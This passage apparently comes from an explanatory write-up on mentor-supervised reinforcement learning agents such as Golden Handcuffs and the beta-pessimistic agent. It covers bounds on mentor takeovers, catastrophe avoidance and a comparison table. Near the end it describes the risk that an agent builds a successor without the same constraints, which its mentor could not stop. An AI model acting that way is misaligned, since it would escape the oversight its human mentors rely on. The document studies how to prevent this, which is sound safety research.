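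A larger L also extends the guarantee to later occurrences of E. If L is 1,024 times the required size, mentors must cause the first 37 occurrences before the agent can cause one itself. With the β-pessimistic agent, the guarantee covers only the first occurrence. Mentors only need to know a safe action when they take over, and don't have to recognize a catastrophe in advance.

### The price of a large L

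The number of takeovers for safety also has a finite bound. On average, over the agent's whole life, there are at most

(L/(1 − γ)) × ln(1/w_μ)

of them, where w_μ is the prior weight of the true world. For the value to fall to −1, the agent must give negative rewards a discounted average probability of at least 1/L. But whenever it gives a negative reward some probability and none arrives, the true world gains weight relative to the rest. This can't continue forever, because the true world starts with weight w_μ and can't exceed 1. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent also worries about rewards many steps ahead.

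A larger L therefore improves safety but weakens the guarantee of independence. With L = 2²⁰, γ = 0.99 and w_μ = 2^(−100), the bound is about 7.3 billion steps, or 230 years at one decision per second. That L protects only against events for which K(E) + C is at most 20 bits, which is probably too few for a realistic catastrophe. Each extra bit doubles both the required L and the bound, so for an event that needs 100 bits, the bound is about 9 × 10³³ steps. The complexity of the world affects the bound much less. If the world's description took a million bits instead of 100, the bound at L = 2²⁰ would be only 10,000 times larger.

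These are upper bounds, and the true numbers may be far lower. In a version of the earlier example where the agent is unsure only whether its rewards will turn to −L, instead of zero, mentors act for about the first 7,100 steps at L = 2²⁰ and γ = 0.99, while the bound allows 73 million. A β-pessimistic agent that reacts to the same level of doubt, with 1 − β = 2/(L + 1), would defer for about 524,000 steps in the original example. Golden Handcuffs starts acting on its own sooner because it discounts disasters far in the future. But this example contains very few kinds of disaster, and nobody has calculated the number of takeovers for the full prior.

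The performance theorem has the same problem. Its constants grow with L² and, in one term, L³. For the values above and a single mentor, it guarantees nothing until about 3 × 10⁴³ steps. The T^(2/3) rate describes how performance improves in the very long run, not how long training would take.

Ebtekar and Cohen name several other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior includes every program. They hope neural networks approximate such a prior well enough for a practical version, but have not tested one. Like the β-pessimistic agent, Golden Handcuffs avoids good events that are new. More adventurous mentors would help with this only if someone could show that they are safe. The guarantee also assumes that mentors never cause the bad event, even when they take over in a situation the agent created.

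The last problem is that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. The mentor might then be unable to stop the successor, even by taking over the original agent. In principle, building a successor can be treated like any other event, and a large enough L would prevent its first occurrence. But the program that recognizes this event would have to tell a dangerous successor from ordinary software, and each additional bit in that program doubles the L required.

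### The agents compared

Kosoy, like Plaut and colleagues, measures regret from the first step, so both sets of performance bounds also limit the harm from traps. The β-pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs need separate safety theorems to bound this harm, since their performance results don't count past damage. In the table, γ is the discount factor, T the number of steps and n the number of state dimensions.

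| Agent | Main assumptions | Performance | Requests for help | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative agent (Kosoy) | Finite list of MDPs; mentor avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Close to the best policy; regret share of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) | Order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | Follows from the regret bound |
| β-pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | True world and mentor among the models | Eventually matches the mentor; no time bound | Probability goes to zero; no time bound | Probably never the first to cause a simple enough event |
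| Pessimistic imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | Mentor among the models | Approaches the mentor's behavior | At most of order T^(2/3) | Probably never does what the mentor never would |
| Reward maximizer near that imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | The same | Can beat the mentor within its KL budget | Whenever the imitator allows no action | Probably as close to the mentor as the budget requires |
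| Asking in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) | Similar states are similarly safe; learnable class of mentor policies | Regret against the mentor of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | The same order | Added danger of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Computable world; real rewards never negative | Close to the best mentor or better on all but about T^(2/3) steps | Order T^(2/3) ln T on schedule, plus a finite number for safety | Never the first to cause E if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C) |
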